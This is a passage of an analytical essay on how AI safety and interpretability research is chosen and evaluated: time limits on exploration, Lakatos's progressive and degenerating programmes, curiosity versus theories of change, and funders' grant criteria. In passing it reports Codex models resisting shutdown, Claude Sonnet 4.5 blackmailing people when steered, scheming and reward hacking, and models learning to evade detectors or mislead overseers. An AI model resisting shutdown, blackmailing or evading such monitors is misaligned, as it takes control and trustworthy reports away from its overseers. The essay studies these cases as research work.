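The team should also list the tasks it abandoned, with the results and the reason for dropping each one. The list takes a few lines in an appendix, but it is probably the least popular of these remedies because each entry weakens the paper. A reviewer who sees four failures may reject a project that would have passed if the team had left them out. Teams will only report abandoned tasks reliably if reviewers and funders stop punishing them for it.

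An exploratory project can't fix its task at the start. Google DeepMind's team accepts tasks chosen to fit an insight the researchers already have, which is reasonable as long as they choose the task before they know its result. When Venhoff and Arcuschin decided to build their hybrid, they did not know whether it would work.

How the researchers found the insight matters too. In the project on invented facts, they tested whether steering changed how often the model said "I don't know". The team concedes that there are many ways to cheat at this task, and that searching for vectors that disrupt the phrase would surely turn some up. They still found the result interesting because they had chosen the components without any reference to refusing to answer, so their search didn't favour success on the test.

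### When the time runs out

Exploration can also fail by never reaching a test. Google DeepMind's team advises researchers to *time-box* it, setting a period in advance and stopping to take stock when it ends. The team aims for two weeks, which it calls aggressive, and drops a direction that shows no promising signs by then. Researchers may follow their curiosity during that period, but every few days they should ask what the big idea is and whether they have been sidetracked. At the end they look for a proxy task, ideally while talking to someone outside the project. If they don't find one and want to continue, they may set one extension with its own time limit, but not a second.

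One extension can make sense, but a second usually doesn't. As an invented example, suppose a direction has a 20% chance of being good. A good direction produces promising results in any two weeks with probability 0.6, and a bad one does so with probability 0.1. After two weeks without promising results, the odds that the direction is good fall from 0.25 to 0.25 × (0.4 / 0.9) ≈ 0.11, which is a 10% chance. After four weeks the chance is under 5%, and the team would probably do better to start something new.

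The right time limit depends on how soon a good direction would show signs of promise. If a good direction had only a 15% chance of showing signs in two weeks, two weeks without any would lower the estimate only from 20% to 19%, and stopping then would be arbitrary. The team acknowledges that some work, such as work on new model architectures, needs longer periods. It also relaxes the advice for researchers with excellent taste or early access to new models.

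One objection is that the most important discoveries come from open-ended work, which short time limits would cut off. The team thinks this might be true, and its members disagree about how much open-ended work there should be. But the team describes the limit as a point at which to make a conscious decision. Researchers can work on a hard problem for a year while giving each approach two weeks. This answers the objection for problems that can be split into short attempts, but some ideas need months before they produce any results.

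When the deadline arrives, a team that badly wants to continue will be tempted to look for any task on which its insight seems to work, which is the five-task problem again. The outsider should therefore ask whether the team found a task and how many it considered.

### Lakatos's test

The philosopher Imre Lakatos described a similar arrangement in science around 1970. A *research programme* has a *hard core* of claims that its supporters agree not to give up, and a *protective belt* of other assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. For Newton's followers, the hard core was his laws of motion and gravity. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept these laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where it must be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, the same reasoning led them to predict a planet called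 Vulcan, which nobody ever found. Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit without it.

Lakatos did not object to protecting the hard core, but he judged a programme by the changes made to its belt. He called the programme *progressive* if each change led to new predictions and some of those predictions came true, and *degenerating* if the changes only explained away failures.

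Nanda and colleagues' scheme fits Lakatos's account fairly well, though they don't draw the comparison. The theory of change is the hard core, and the North Star and proxy tasks are the belt. A team can therefore apply Lakatos's test to any revision. Suppose the lie detector fails, and the team says that the lies in the dataset were too trivial for the model to represent as lies. If that is right, the detector should do better on serious lies, including lies from a model the team hasn't tried yet. Checking this prediction teaches the team something even if the prediction is wrong, whereas just switching to another dataset only protects the team's method.

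The study of shutdown resistance contains an unresolved example. Codex models sometimes resisted shutdown despite a clear instruction, and Google DeepMind's team speculated that models specialised for programming may be drawn to anything that looks like a coding puzzle, including a shutdown script. So far this explains only the exception that prompted it, but it also makes new predictions that someone with access to the models could test. These models should also tamper with puzzle-like scripts that have nothing to do with shutdown, and they should resist less when disabling the shutdown takes no programming.

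The comparison fails in one important respect, because much of a theory of change makes no prediction that a laboratory could test. Newton's laws, together with assumptions about the planets, made predictions that could fail, and everyone could see the failures accumulate. A team could run a progressive series of experiments on lie detection for years while its assumption that developers would act on an alarm remained false. Lakatos also judged the hard core by the progress of the whole programme, whereas in Google DeepMind's scheme confidence in the project comes from confidence in the theory of change. Someone has to check the theory of change by other means, for example by asking developers what they would do with the tool.

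### Giving up the theory of change

Keeping the theory of change fixed within one project is easy to defend, because one failure seldom shows whether the method, the task or the whole idea was wrong. Repeated failures over several projects are stronger evidence against the theory. Suppose a team gives its theory of change a 50% chance of being right, and each new approach succeeds with probability 0.3 if the theory is right and 0.02 if it is wrong. One failure lowers the estimate to 42%, which is little reason to stop. Five independent failures lower it to 16%, even though each could be blamed on the approach. The natural time to review a theory of change is therefore between projects. Google DeepMind's team works roughly like this. It thinks about strategy every so often, rather than from first principles for each project.

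The team's retreat from full reverse-engineering is an example of such a review. The team lists several obstacles that had not gone away. Models store concepts in overlapping patterns across many layers, which makes the concepts hard to separate. If researchers remove a component to see what it does, other components may compensate and hide its role. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of vanishing. Models have also become harder to analyse because they now use outside tools and work through long chains of reasoning that involve random choices. No single obstacle is decisive, and the team can't rule out that full reverse-engineering would succeed with more time and money.

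The team changed its theory of change, which is the whole argument that leads to the outcome. It had hoped to make AGI go well through a general, deep understanding of models, and it now prefers arguments in which partial understanding is enough. The team says, correctly, that its ultimate hope for AGI to go well did not change. But describing what it gave up as a North Star makes the revision sound smaller than it was. If a theory of change counted as stable whenever the final outcome stayed the same, no safety researcher would ever change theirs.

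Failure was only part of the team's reason for changing its approach. The team thinks the strongest argument for the new approach is that it seems to have impact, and the team also had better problems to work on because of newer models. It can be reasonable to replace a theory of change with a better one even if nobody has refuted it. A disappointing theory may also be worth keeping if the alternatives are worse, which was Hubinger's reply to Segerie about interpretability.

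The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in AI alignment, had much less to measure when it changed course. It had begun new research directions in 2017 and kept most of the results private. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), MIRI reported limited progress on them and said its research leaders were turning much of their attention to finding more promising paths. It also quoted its executive director, Nate Soares, who said more bluntly that the directions had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in them to keep them as the main effort.

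MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) explains that the institute was looking for new approaches with better odds of solving the alignment problem, so it still expected to reduce risk by solving that problem. It also continued its older work on the theory of how intelligent agents reason and plan. In this report's terms, MIRI had given up only an intermediate goal, or a family of them, after about three years.

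The deeper change came in 2023, when MIRI adopted three new objectives. The first was to make it more likely that the major governments would agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. MIRI had once hoped to find a technical solution in time to prevent catastrophe. It now aimed to prevent the same catastrophe mainly by persuading governments to stop.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether MIRI gave up its 2017 research directions too early, too late or at the right time. Researchers can legitimately stop because they have lost hope in a direction, and they often have the best evidence about it, but nobody else can check that evidence, especially when the work is private. MIRI did say that it had made less concrete progress than it expected. If it had published in 2017 what it expected to have by 2020, readers could have compared that with its actual progress, and other researchers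 considering similar work would have learnt more from the failure.

A new theory of change also alters the value of work already done. A partial result on how to build an aligned system is worth less to an organisation trying to stop anyone from building one soon. A clear demonstration that a current model deceives its developers may be worth more, because it could help persuade a government, even if its original purpose was only to test a detector.

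## What should give confidence in a project: its theory of change, curiosity or understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team bases its confidence in a project on the project's theory of change. Other researchers disagree with this approach. Some trust curiosity and good taste, some trust a deep understanding of how models work, and some want a project to address the hardest part of the alignment problem.

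### A theory of change with regular tests

The team's main priority is for AGI to go well, and it wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It believes that long-term progress can usually be divided into shorter steps, and that researchers get further for the same effort when they can test each step. It concludes that researchers should pick projects with a plausible way to reduce risk and check them against proxy tasks.

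*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* considers how much of this depends on the team's own aims. Someone who only wants to understand neural networks has less need of a North Star, but should still test insights on objective tasks. Someone who expects AGI in 20 years should still want quick feedback. The team gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives within two to five years, partly because today's models would then be better stand-ins for the dangerous ones. Readers confident that AGI is much further away will share less of the team's urgency.

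Most of the argument therefore depends on the value of feedback. But feedback speeds up progress only toward what researchers measure. The team had plenty of quick feedback on its sparse autoencoders in 2024 but learnt little from it.

One objection is that AGI may be nothing like today's language models. The team replies that almost all experimental safety work would then lose value, including its own. The team expects the first truly dangerous systems to look fairly similar to current ones if AGI comes soon. For people who disagree, it suggests studying questions that have stayed relevant across several kinds of network, such as how a network stores overlapping concepts.

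The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expects too many to do so because many find this kind of work the most appealing. So it thinks the *marginal* researcher, meaning the next person deciding what to work on, should probably move toward proxy tasks. This could be true even if curiosity has produced the field's best results, since a newcomer may find more neglected problems elsewhere.

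Curiosity-driven work may be over-supplied. The team has the impression that most people in interpretability favour it, but finds it hard to tell whether full reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded. The advice would also stop being right if enough people followed it.

Nanda doesn't rely entirely on detailed theories of change. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that predicting the future is hard. He is most convinced by the argument that people are probably safer if they understand a dangerous thing.

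### Breakthroughs that nobody planned

Richard Ngo, who had objected to Segerie's reasoning about new science in 2023, made a similar objection in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's team. He argued that open-ended curiosity often drives important scientific contributions, and that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. If so, researchers who insist on a theory of change will avoid the work that could matter most. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how mechanics or evolution would change the world before inventing their theories, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

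Segerie had objected that the earlier version of this argument could be used to defend any line of research, so somebody still has to compare the actual prospects. In that exchange, Ngo advised researchers to look for deep problems that show fascinating phenomena, especially where they can get rapid feedback from reality. This standard is usable and doesn't require a theory of change. Ngo and Google DeepMind's team also agree about the value of feedback.

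Famous examples are a biased sample, though. Newton was also curious about alchemy and spent years on it without comparable results. To learn how well curiosity works, we would need to know about all the people who followed it, including those who found nothing.

Another commenter worried that curiosity had driven much of the AI progress that created the danger. Ngo replied that AI researchers in the first decades were trying to understand cognition, and that the field put this aside when it began to scale up deep learning and optimise for more legible metrics. He admitted that this answer wasn't fully satisfactory, because it is easy to make such a theory fit the past.

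Google DeepMind's team treats the choice as one between *exploring* and *exploiting*. A researcher exploits by continuing with the best option known so far, and explores by trying something that may be better or worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has twelve months and a familiar direction that yields 1 unit of value a month. A new direction has a 10% chance of yielding 5 units a month and otherwise yields nothing. If the team finds out which after *m* months and can then switch back, exploring yields on average

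0.5*m* + 1.4(12 − *m*) = 16.8 − 0.9*m*.

The 0.5 is the average monthly yield while the team doesn't know whether the new direction is good. The 1.4 is the average once it does, because it then keeps the new direction if it is good (0.1 × 5) and returns to the old one if it isn't (0.9 × 1). Staying with the familiar direction yields 12 units. Exploring yields 15.9 if the team finds out after one month, 11.4 if it takes six, and 6 if the team never checks and so never switches back.

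Exploring can therefore be the better choice even when it will probably fail, as Ngo believes, but in this example any failure has to come quickly, which is a reason to time-box exploration. Exploring is also less worthwhile when little time is left. With two months to go, spending the first month exploring yields an average of 1.9 units over the two months, while not exploring yields 2.

The result also depends on how valuable the best outcome is. If the new direction could yield 50 units a month, exploring it would have an expected value of about 65 units, compared with 12 for not exploring, even if the team needed six months to find out whether it works. Ngo thinks some scientific breakthroughs are worth that much, and nobody can determine that value from a project plan.

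In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo also writes that the most productive intellectual environments strongly encourage unusual thinking. He expects evidence from economics, sociology and politics to improve technical alignment work, because he thinks the same principles of agency apply at every scale. A researcher who had to name a proxy task for that idea in the first week would probably drop it, which would be a loss if the idea is right.

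### Galileo's question

David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, responded to the team in *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), adapted from a workshop talk. He compares pragmatic interpretability to the work of Venetian glassmakers around 1600, who ground fine glass into lenses that corrected blurry vision. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard of it the next year, built his own, and improved the magnification from three-fold to twenty-fold. When he showed the Venetian Senate ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, the senators doubled his salary.

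Galileo then pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look. He saw the moons of Jupiter, which gave him evidence for Copernicus's view that the earth is a planet. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity, because it gives us a second example of intelligence, and one we can take apart. He concludes that researchers should ask what thinking is even if the answer has no practical use.

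A reader called Davi liked the message but objected that Galileo had not acted out of idle curiosity. He had long wrestled with the deepest scientific questions of his time, and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed, and added more of this background to his post. Another reader said that Galileo could now expect definite answers to questions that had previously allowed only speculation.

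The corrected story of Galileo is better advice than the original. He had an important open question and a new instrument to point at things nobody had examined so closely. He had no theory of change in the safety researcher's sense, since discovering Jupiter's moons would not make anyone safer. The example therefore supports Ngo's view of theories of change, and the Google DeepMind team's view that a project needs a question and a way to check the answer.

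In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Stanford researcher Christopher Potts (2025) gives a longer list of fields once dismissed as obscure, including number theory before modern encryption and neural networks before their recent success. The list has the same bias as the story of Newton, because it leaves out the fields that stayed obscure. But Potts mostly draws a modest conclusion from it, that people should be slow to dismiss whole areas and should assess their claims one by one.

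### Jack Lindsey's team

Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic relies on curiosity for most of a project. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team takes an interesting question or behaviour and tries probes, steering and other tools until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful before that, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

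The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google DeepMind's main example of a good proxy task, began with curiosity. The researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed people more.

Another example is a project led by Christina Lu at MATS, with Lindsey as a supervisor. It started with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot presents to its users. The team spent a month or two trying things without a precise goal, and eventually noticed that the first principal component, the direction along which its data varied most, seemed to represent the Assistant. This suggested objective tests of whether holding the model's activity at a high value along that direction makes the model resist jailbreaks better and show less odd sycophancy, without losing capabilities. Google DeepMind's team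 thinks these tests kept the project rigorous, but that it might have made no progress if Lu's team had tried to think of them at the start.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique of judging interpretability by task scores, tells researchers to commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. Lu's team did not have to choose, because it worked on understanding and used the metrics to test whether it had succeeded.

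Google DeepMind's team gives two reasons for the success of Lindsey's group: the group has excellent *taste*, meaning judgement about which threads are worth following, and it gets to examine new models and private training data before almost anyone else. An outsider can't easily separate the two, because someone with ordinary taste would also find interesting things in a model that nobody had looked at. Researchers' taste could be tested by asking them to predict which of several threads will work out and recording how often they are right over a few years. Until somebody does this, taste is a good reason to trust only a few people with long records.

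Google DeepMind's team suggests that everyone else compromise by choosing a setting that looks valuable under several theories of change, then following their curiosity within it. Its examples include models that reason at length, real cases of deception or reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend), and whether models have goals or beliefs. The team also prefers neglected settings, and thinks a researcher can have a large impact much more easily by working on reasoning models than on SAEs. It advises researchers who explore several times without confirming anything interesting to consider focused projects for a while, partly to build their skills.

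This compromise gives curious researchers a lot of freedom, but the settings still have to look relevant to future AI now. Ngo's point was that people often can't see the relevance of a great discovery beforehand, so the compromise doesn't fully answer him. The team also excludes model organisms, toy models and very small language models from its list, yet the strongest recent case for full understanding comes from research on small models.

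### Methods that somebody can explain

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues that some researchers should aim to understand neural networks fully, the goal that Google DeepMind's team gave up. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published a few days after the team's post in December 2025, he says that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so safety methods will have to work on models unlike those they were developed on. He thinks a method is more likely to keep working if researchers understand why it works, and that they are more likely to get some warning if it fails. He compares working without that understanding to fixing broken software by changing settings until it runs, which leaves you with no idea when it will break again.

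The makers of a lie detector for an AI model can't tell from its test score alone which changes in the next model would break it. If they also know how the model computes what it believes and which part of that computation the detector reads, they can look for the same computation in the next model before trusting the detector there.

Gao also thinks understanding makes it easier to distinguish explanations that predict the same behaviour, for example when judging whether a model is scheming. Similarly, programmers often look for an error by having the program print messages as it runs, but they learn only a little from each message. With a debugger, they can inspect the program directly and may find that several of their assumptions were wrong.

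Gao argues that researchers can tell whether such work is making progress because it has surprisingly good feedback, and he describes two kinds of measure. For *feature quality*, researchers write an explanation of when a component of the model is active, use it to predict the component's activity, and replace the real values in the model with the predicted ones. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. For *circuit faithfulness*, they start with a *circuit*, a small set of components thought to carry out some behaviour. They then change the model's activity in ways that shouldn't affect the behaviour if their account of the circuit is correct, and check that the behaviour persists. The strictest version of this test he mentions is *causal scrubbing*.

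According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures of this kind, so researchers start with weaker measures and try to work up to stronger ones. But a result that passes a stricter test can look no more impressive than an earlier one that passed an easier test, so researchers have little incentive to write the paper. He thinks the field should give more credit for rigour.

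Gao's evidence of progress is *circuit sparsity*, a method he and his colleagues developed. They train small models from scratch so that each behaviour depends on few components. In 2022, other researchers traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit contained over 1,500 channels, and the researchers didn't try to explain the network's other layers. Gao reports that his team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and that a person can often fully understand the circuit in a day.

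The test was also slightly stricter than in 2022. To show that the other components don't matter, researchers replace those components' activity with an average. The 2022 researchers averaged over sentences from the same task, which gives an average that can still carry information about the task. Gao's team averaged over the full range of training text.

Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team built models to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 researchers studied an existing one. Neurons picked at random from his models are also much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. The method itself can't scale to the most capable models. He hopes it will lead to a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, which would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He also hopes it may help explain small parts of existing models.

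Google DeepMind's team would judge this work by whether it helps with tasks. Gao's feature-quality test resembles the loss recovered by an SAE, but it is harder to cheat because the substituted activations come from an explanation that a person can read. A high score would still not show what the explanations had missed.

### Can anyone understand a whole model?

One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thought full understanding was unattainable, because an AI system absorbs much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of it. A weaker goal is to be able to answer any particular question, given enough time. Being certain of an answer would still require accounting for everything, since hidden structure elsewhere in the model could overturn it. A third goal is to get answers that are much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods. The commenter had once been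 more hopeful about this, but noted that models compensate when researchers disable a component, and that some components work against others. The commenter also didn't see why this goal would still count as ambitious.

Gao had already conceded in the post that full understanding might be impossible, but he argued that research should make big bets with big payoffs. That is a reason for some people to try, but not for a developer to count on the result. The commenter agreed that some people should try, and expected the work to provide new abilities and carry over to very different systems.

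Nanda once made the same bet. He told 80,000 Hours that he had been inspired by finding an unexpectedly beautiful algorithm in a small model trained on modular addition. He still thinks it was right to see how far such work could go, but he no longer expects interpretability, or anything else, to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. He compares such a guarantee to one that a particular person will never betray you. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* similarly argues that the problems of interpretability don't look fundamentally easier than those of testing behaviour, though it still recommends interpretability as one of a developer's safeguards.

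Nanda's team also thinks a network contains some clear structure that determines the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have had success with the clear structure but have made little progress on the tail. The team is content to leave the tail unexplained if it can limit the tail's effects. That is reasonable if dangerous behaviour, such as long-term planning against the developers, needs clear structure. But if a model could deceive people through many small rules of thumb, the team's methods would miss the deception.

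Another commenter made perhaps the best argument for Gao's side. Many pragmatic methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then select or train models to reduce it. This favours models that behave badly without showing the signal, so the method becomes less useful the more developers rely on it. Deeper understanding might let developers find and correct the cause of the behaviour, and might be harder to evade. This makes full understanding worth pursuing even if it is some way off, provided researchers have the time.

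Potts wants deep theory too, and compares AI researchers who reject it to epidemiologists who think they can do without genetics. But he said that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would put a massive amount of adversarial testing first and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment. In August 2025 he wrote that he still couldn't point to a success story for interpretability in safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, its developers found and fixed the problem without analyzing the model's internals, as far as the public knows.

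The following month, Anthropic published its work on steering Sonnet 4.5, which comes closer to the story he wanted. It is a success for working with a model's internals, but it gives little support to deep theory, because the method helped even though the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model.

### Engineering and luck

In his comment defending curiosity, Ngo also complained that much of AI safety no longer even aspires to solve misalignment and often seems aimed at writing a persuasive memo for politicians. He later said that his harshest words were not mainly about pragmatic interpretability, which he considered more principled than his other examples, though he still saw it as a step in the same direction. A project to stop models from acting differently when tested could help developers fix the models, but it could also drift into producing evidence to convince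 politicians and company leaders.

Rohin Shah replied that the great majority of the world's progress comes from what Ngo had called "marginalist" approaches, which make many limited improvements. Anyone who thinks such approaches can succeed should therefore favour them. Methods such as AI control and monitoring the chain of thought could prevent a catastrophe, though developers might not know beforehand that they had done enough.

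Ngo distinguished engineering, which uses whatever works to make models more aligned, from science, which could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. If the science succeeds, we can know in advance that it has. He claimed that a contribution has to be principled to be *robustly* positive, not that everyone would die without such science. He thought engineering might lower the risk, but only if we get lucky, and that trying to get lucky can also do harm. Mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the theory of how intelligent agents reason and plan, were roughly the only parts of the field that seemed robustly good to him. He wasn't sure whether most of the rest was good or bad.

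Shah agreed that engineering could do harm, but said this is true of nearly any action, including a donation to a malaria charity. He thought any reasonable part of the safety community, including its scientists, had at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he still expected engineering to reduce risk substantially overall. He and Ngo disagreed about the facts if Ngo expected no benefit on average, or about how to make decisions if Ngo expected a benefit but rejected the work because it could backfire.

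He was also surprised to learn that Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50%. Shah thinks success in a complicated situation usually follows an S-shaped curve, such as

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)),

where *P* is the chance that things go well and *x* combines everything that affects it. The curve is steepest in the middle, so if the outcome is uncertain, many different improvements should help. Suppose the chance of success is 70%, and a project raises *x* by 0.2. The chance rises to 74%.

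This doesn't follow if the 70% comes from not knowing which of two worlds we are in. Suppose there is a 70% chance that success is 99% likely and a 30% chance that it is only 1% likely. The overall chance of success is still about 70%, but the same project adds only about 0.2 percentage points, because both worlds are on the flat parts of the curve, where a project changes the chance of success very little. Two people who agree on the overall risk can therefore differ by a factor of twenty in how much they value the project.

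Shah mentioned such a split as one way to reconcile Ngo's views. Another was that people have almost no ability to tell which changes are improvements. He considered both rather exotic, but Ngo's stated doubts are closer to the second. The curve shows how much a push is worth, but not whether a project pushes up or down.

Shah's argument about decisions is more convincing. A rule that excluded everything with a real chance of backfiring would also exclude science, including work in Ngo's own field, because a theory of how intelligence works could help people build more dangerous systems. Ngo's request for work whose success we could recognise in advance is more useful, because a developer has to decide whether to release a model before seeing what it does, but such work may not be possible.

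### Starting with the hardest case

In *My Research Methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes how he tests ideas for training AI systems. He proposes a training method, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces a badly misaligned system. If he finds one, he changes the proposal and tries again. The story doesn't have to be likely. A proposal gives confidence when nobody can find any such story.

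ARC used the method in its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond while its owners watch through a camera. The system may know that a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera. The owners want a "reporter" that answers questions using what the system knows, so they train one on cases where they are sure of the right answers. The reporter might learn to translate the system's knowledge honestly, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the camera would believe. Both kinds of reporter give the same answers in every training case, so a perfect training score can't distinguish them. But the second kind would give the owners wrong answers when someone has tampered with the camera to fool them.

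This gives quick feedback, because a researcher can rule out a proposal on paper without running an experiment. It also reveals a problem with the lie detector. Its makers trained it on lies they already knew about, so instead of lies it may detect statements that people would recognise as false.

Nobody can yet predict whether real training would produce the honest reporter or the bad one. If it favours the honest one, researchers could spend years on a problem that doesn't arise. Looking for a method that works in both cases is a good response to this uncertainty if such a method exists. If every proposal has a counterexample, developers will have to use one that merely seems likely to work, and they will need experiments to choose it.

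The more thorough the search for a counterexample, the more reassuring it is to find none. If three friendly colleagues have looked for an afternoon, their failure to find one is very weak evidence that none exists.

Nate Soares of MIRI made a broader complaint in *On How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* (2022), where he argued that most of the plans he reviewed avoided or assumed away what he considered the central difficulty. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will extend far beyond anything in its training, and that its good behaviour will not extend with them. He compares this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who invented contraception once they were clever enough. If he is right, a project can achieve all its goals and still contribute very little when it matters.

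Some researchers deny that abilities will outrun good behaviour in this way. Shah's reply to Ngo suggests another answer, that partial measures can prevent a catastrophe without solving the whole problem. A detector that catches a less capable model scheming could give developers a reason to stop before they build the one Soares fears. A single project therefore doesn't have to address the central difficulty. But every researcher can use this excuse, and the field could end up with hundreds of sensible projects that all leave the difficulty to someone else. Soares's complaint is therefore stronger against the field's overall choice of projects than against any single project.

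Working on the hard part doesn't guarantee progress either, as MIRI found with its 2017 research directions.

### What evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as whether future systems will resemble today's. Researchers can get some evidence by trying methods developed on older models on newer ones, as Anthropic did with its steering vectors, with mixed results. The spread of models that reason at length is another test, and Google DeepMind's team reports that standard interpretability techniques often break on them. The shift to such models took only a couple of years and happened within the same broad type of model, which should worry anyone who relies on today's methods. But the shift doesn't yet favour Gao, whose own methods work on much smaller models. To test his claim directly, researchers could take some methods they can explain and some they can't,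 and compare how many of each still work after the next such change.

Another factual question is how much time is left, which forecasts and measured trends in AI capabilities can help estimate. A shorter estimate favours methods that already work. But if AI systems can do much of the research, the number of years left may be a poor guide to how much research can get done. The commenter who defended Gao's approach considered a research agenda promising if it could lead somewhere with ten years of effort, perhaps including a lot of AI labour.

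The hardest factual question is how *heavy-tailed* research returns are, meaning how much of the total value comes from a few enormous successes. Suppose one curiosity-driven project in 200 is worth 1,000 units and the rest are worth nothing, while every focused project is worth 3. Curiosity-driven projects are then worth more on average, at 5 units each. But someone who examined 50 of them would have a 78% chance (0.995⁵⁰) of finding no successes and would then conclude that curiosity was useless. Someone who read only the biographies of great scientists would overrate it. Better evidence would come from complete lists of projects, such as every project in several years of a training programme, followed up long enough for the rare successes to appear, though for work on AGI that may take longer than the time available.

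Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Christiano wants a method that works in every plausible scenario, whereas Google DeepMind's team is willing to rely on several that will probably help. Ngo is less willing than Shah to accept a gamble with a good average result. Experiments can show what we would give up by taking each attitude, but people can still reasonably disagree about how much to give up for assurance.

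The disagreement between Lindsey and Google DeepMind's team over when to introduce an objective task is also about method, but it is much easier to test. A training programme could ask half its teams to choose a task in the first week and the other half to wait until the end. Judges who didn't know when each team had chosen its task could then compare the results.

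## How funders and reviewers estimate a project's value

Researchers can debate the roles of curiosity and theories of change for years, but funders often have only weeks to decide whether to fund a particular proposal. They usually know less about the subject than the applicants, who have strong reasons to be optimistic about their own project.

A funder can look for weak links in a theory of change without being an expert on the method. The applicants' track record shows whether they finish what they start. It is weaker evidence that their work lowers risk, because a team can fail many times without anyone noticing. Funders may also consider *neglectedness*, meaning how little money and effort others put into a problem. The first people to work on a problem can usually try the most promising ideas, which leaves less promising ones for people who join later.

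Neglectedness is a rough guide to a grant's *marginal effect*, which is the difference between what happens with the money and what would have happened without it. If another funder would have paid for the same project, the grant's marginal effect is whatever that funder does with the money it saved. A team that made good use of its first $100,000 may have no comparably good use for the next million. Most funders ask experts about the research itself.

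### Three funders' criteria

The Alignment Project is a grant programme led by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), with money from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists. For the first round in 2025, AISI's *How to apply* listed five criteria: a proposal should be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and its team should be likely to deliver it. A proposal had to meet all five, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The theory of change came under "actionable", where applicants explained how their findings would reach people who could use them.

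Applicants for AISI's alignment funding first sent in a short form, with up to 500 words on the problem and 500 on what they would produce. The published timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the results. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that AISI received over 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Most of the selection therefore happened at the short-form stage, where AISI rejected about seven in eight applicants.

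AISI's staff then helped the shortlisted teams sharpen their theories of change, plans and budgets. The researcher assigned to a team could not sit on the final panel, because someone who has spent weeks improving a proposal will probably want it to win. AISI calls this "advocacy bias". When a project ends, AISI reads the final report to check that the team achieved the agreed outcomes. This should catch a team that did not do the work, but it could miss a failure that the report does not reveal.

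Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder, was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, lists theory of change, track record, strategic judgement, awareness of risks, cost-effectiveness and scale as criteria. The funder's staff weigh these "holistically", without a formula. They usually prefer to start new grantees on $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and to consider renewal after seeing some results.

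The call also suggests testing research proposals by asking whether any of the most plausible results would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. A funder can apply this test before the results are known. If no result would change what anyone does, the project has little practical value, even if its methods are excellent.

Of the three funders, only the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) describes a numerical score. According to its *Our grantmaking process*, one fund manager assesses each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may then add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3.

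| | AISI | Coefficient Giving (governance) | ARM Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | Applicants describe a pathway to use | A main criterion | Preferred, but a vaguer case can succeed |
| Track record | Part of the team's ability to deliver | A main criterion | Favoured, but newcomers can succeed |
| Value for money | Reasonable, justified budget | Includes costs the project imposes on others | What the additional money would achieve |
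| Possible harm | Applicants consider project risks | Applicants identify and prioritise downside risks | Managers screen out likely large harms |
| Decision rule | Pass all five criteria, then expert review | Overall judgement | Average score above a threshold |

None of the three names neglectedness as a criterion, though AISI asks about gaps in existing knowledge and the ARM Fund asks about the effect of additional money.

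How funders combine their criteria can matter as much as the criteria themselves. Requiring a proposal to pass every test favours solid all-round proposals over uneven ones. ARIA, a British research agency that belongs to AISI's coalition, expects proposals to its own programmes to "spike", meaning to be strong on some criteria and weaker on others. A brilliant idea with no obvious user might do well under ARIA's rule but fail under AISI's.

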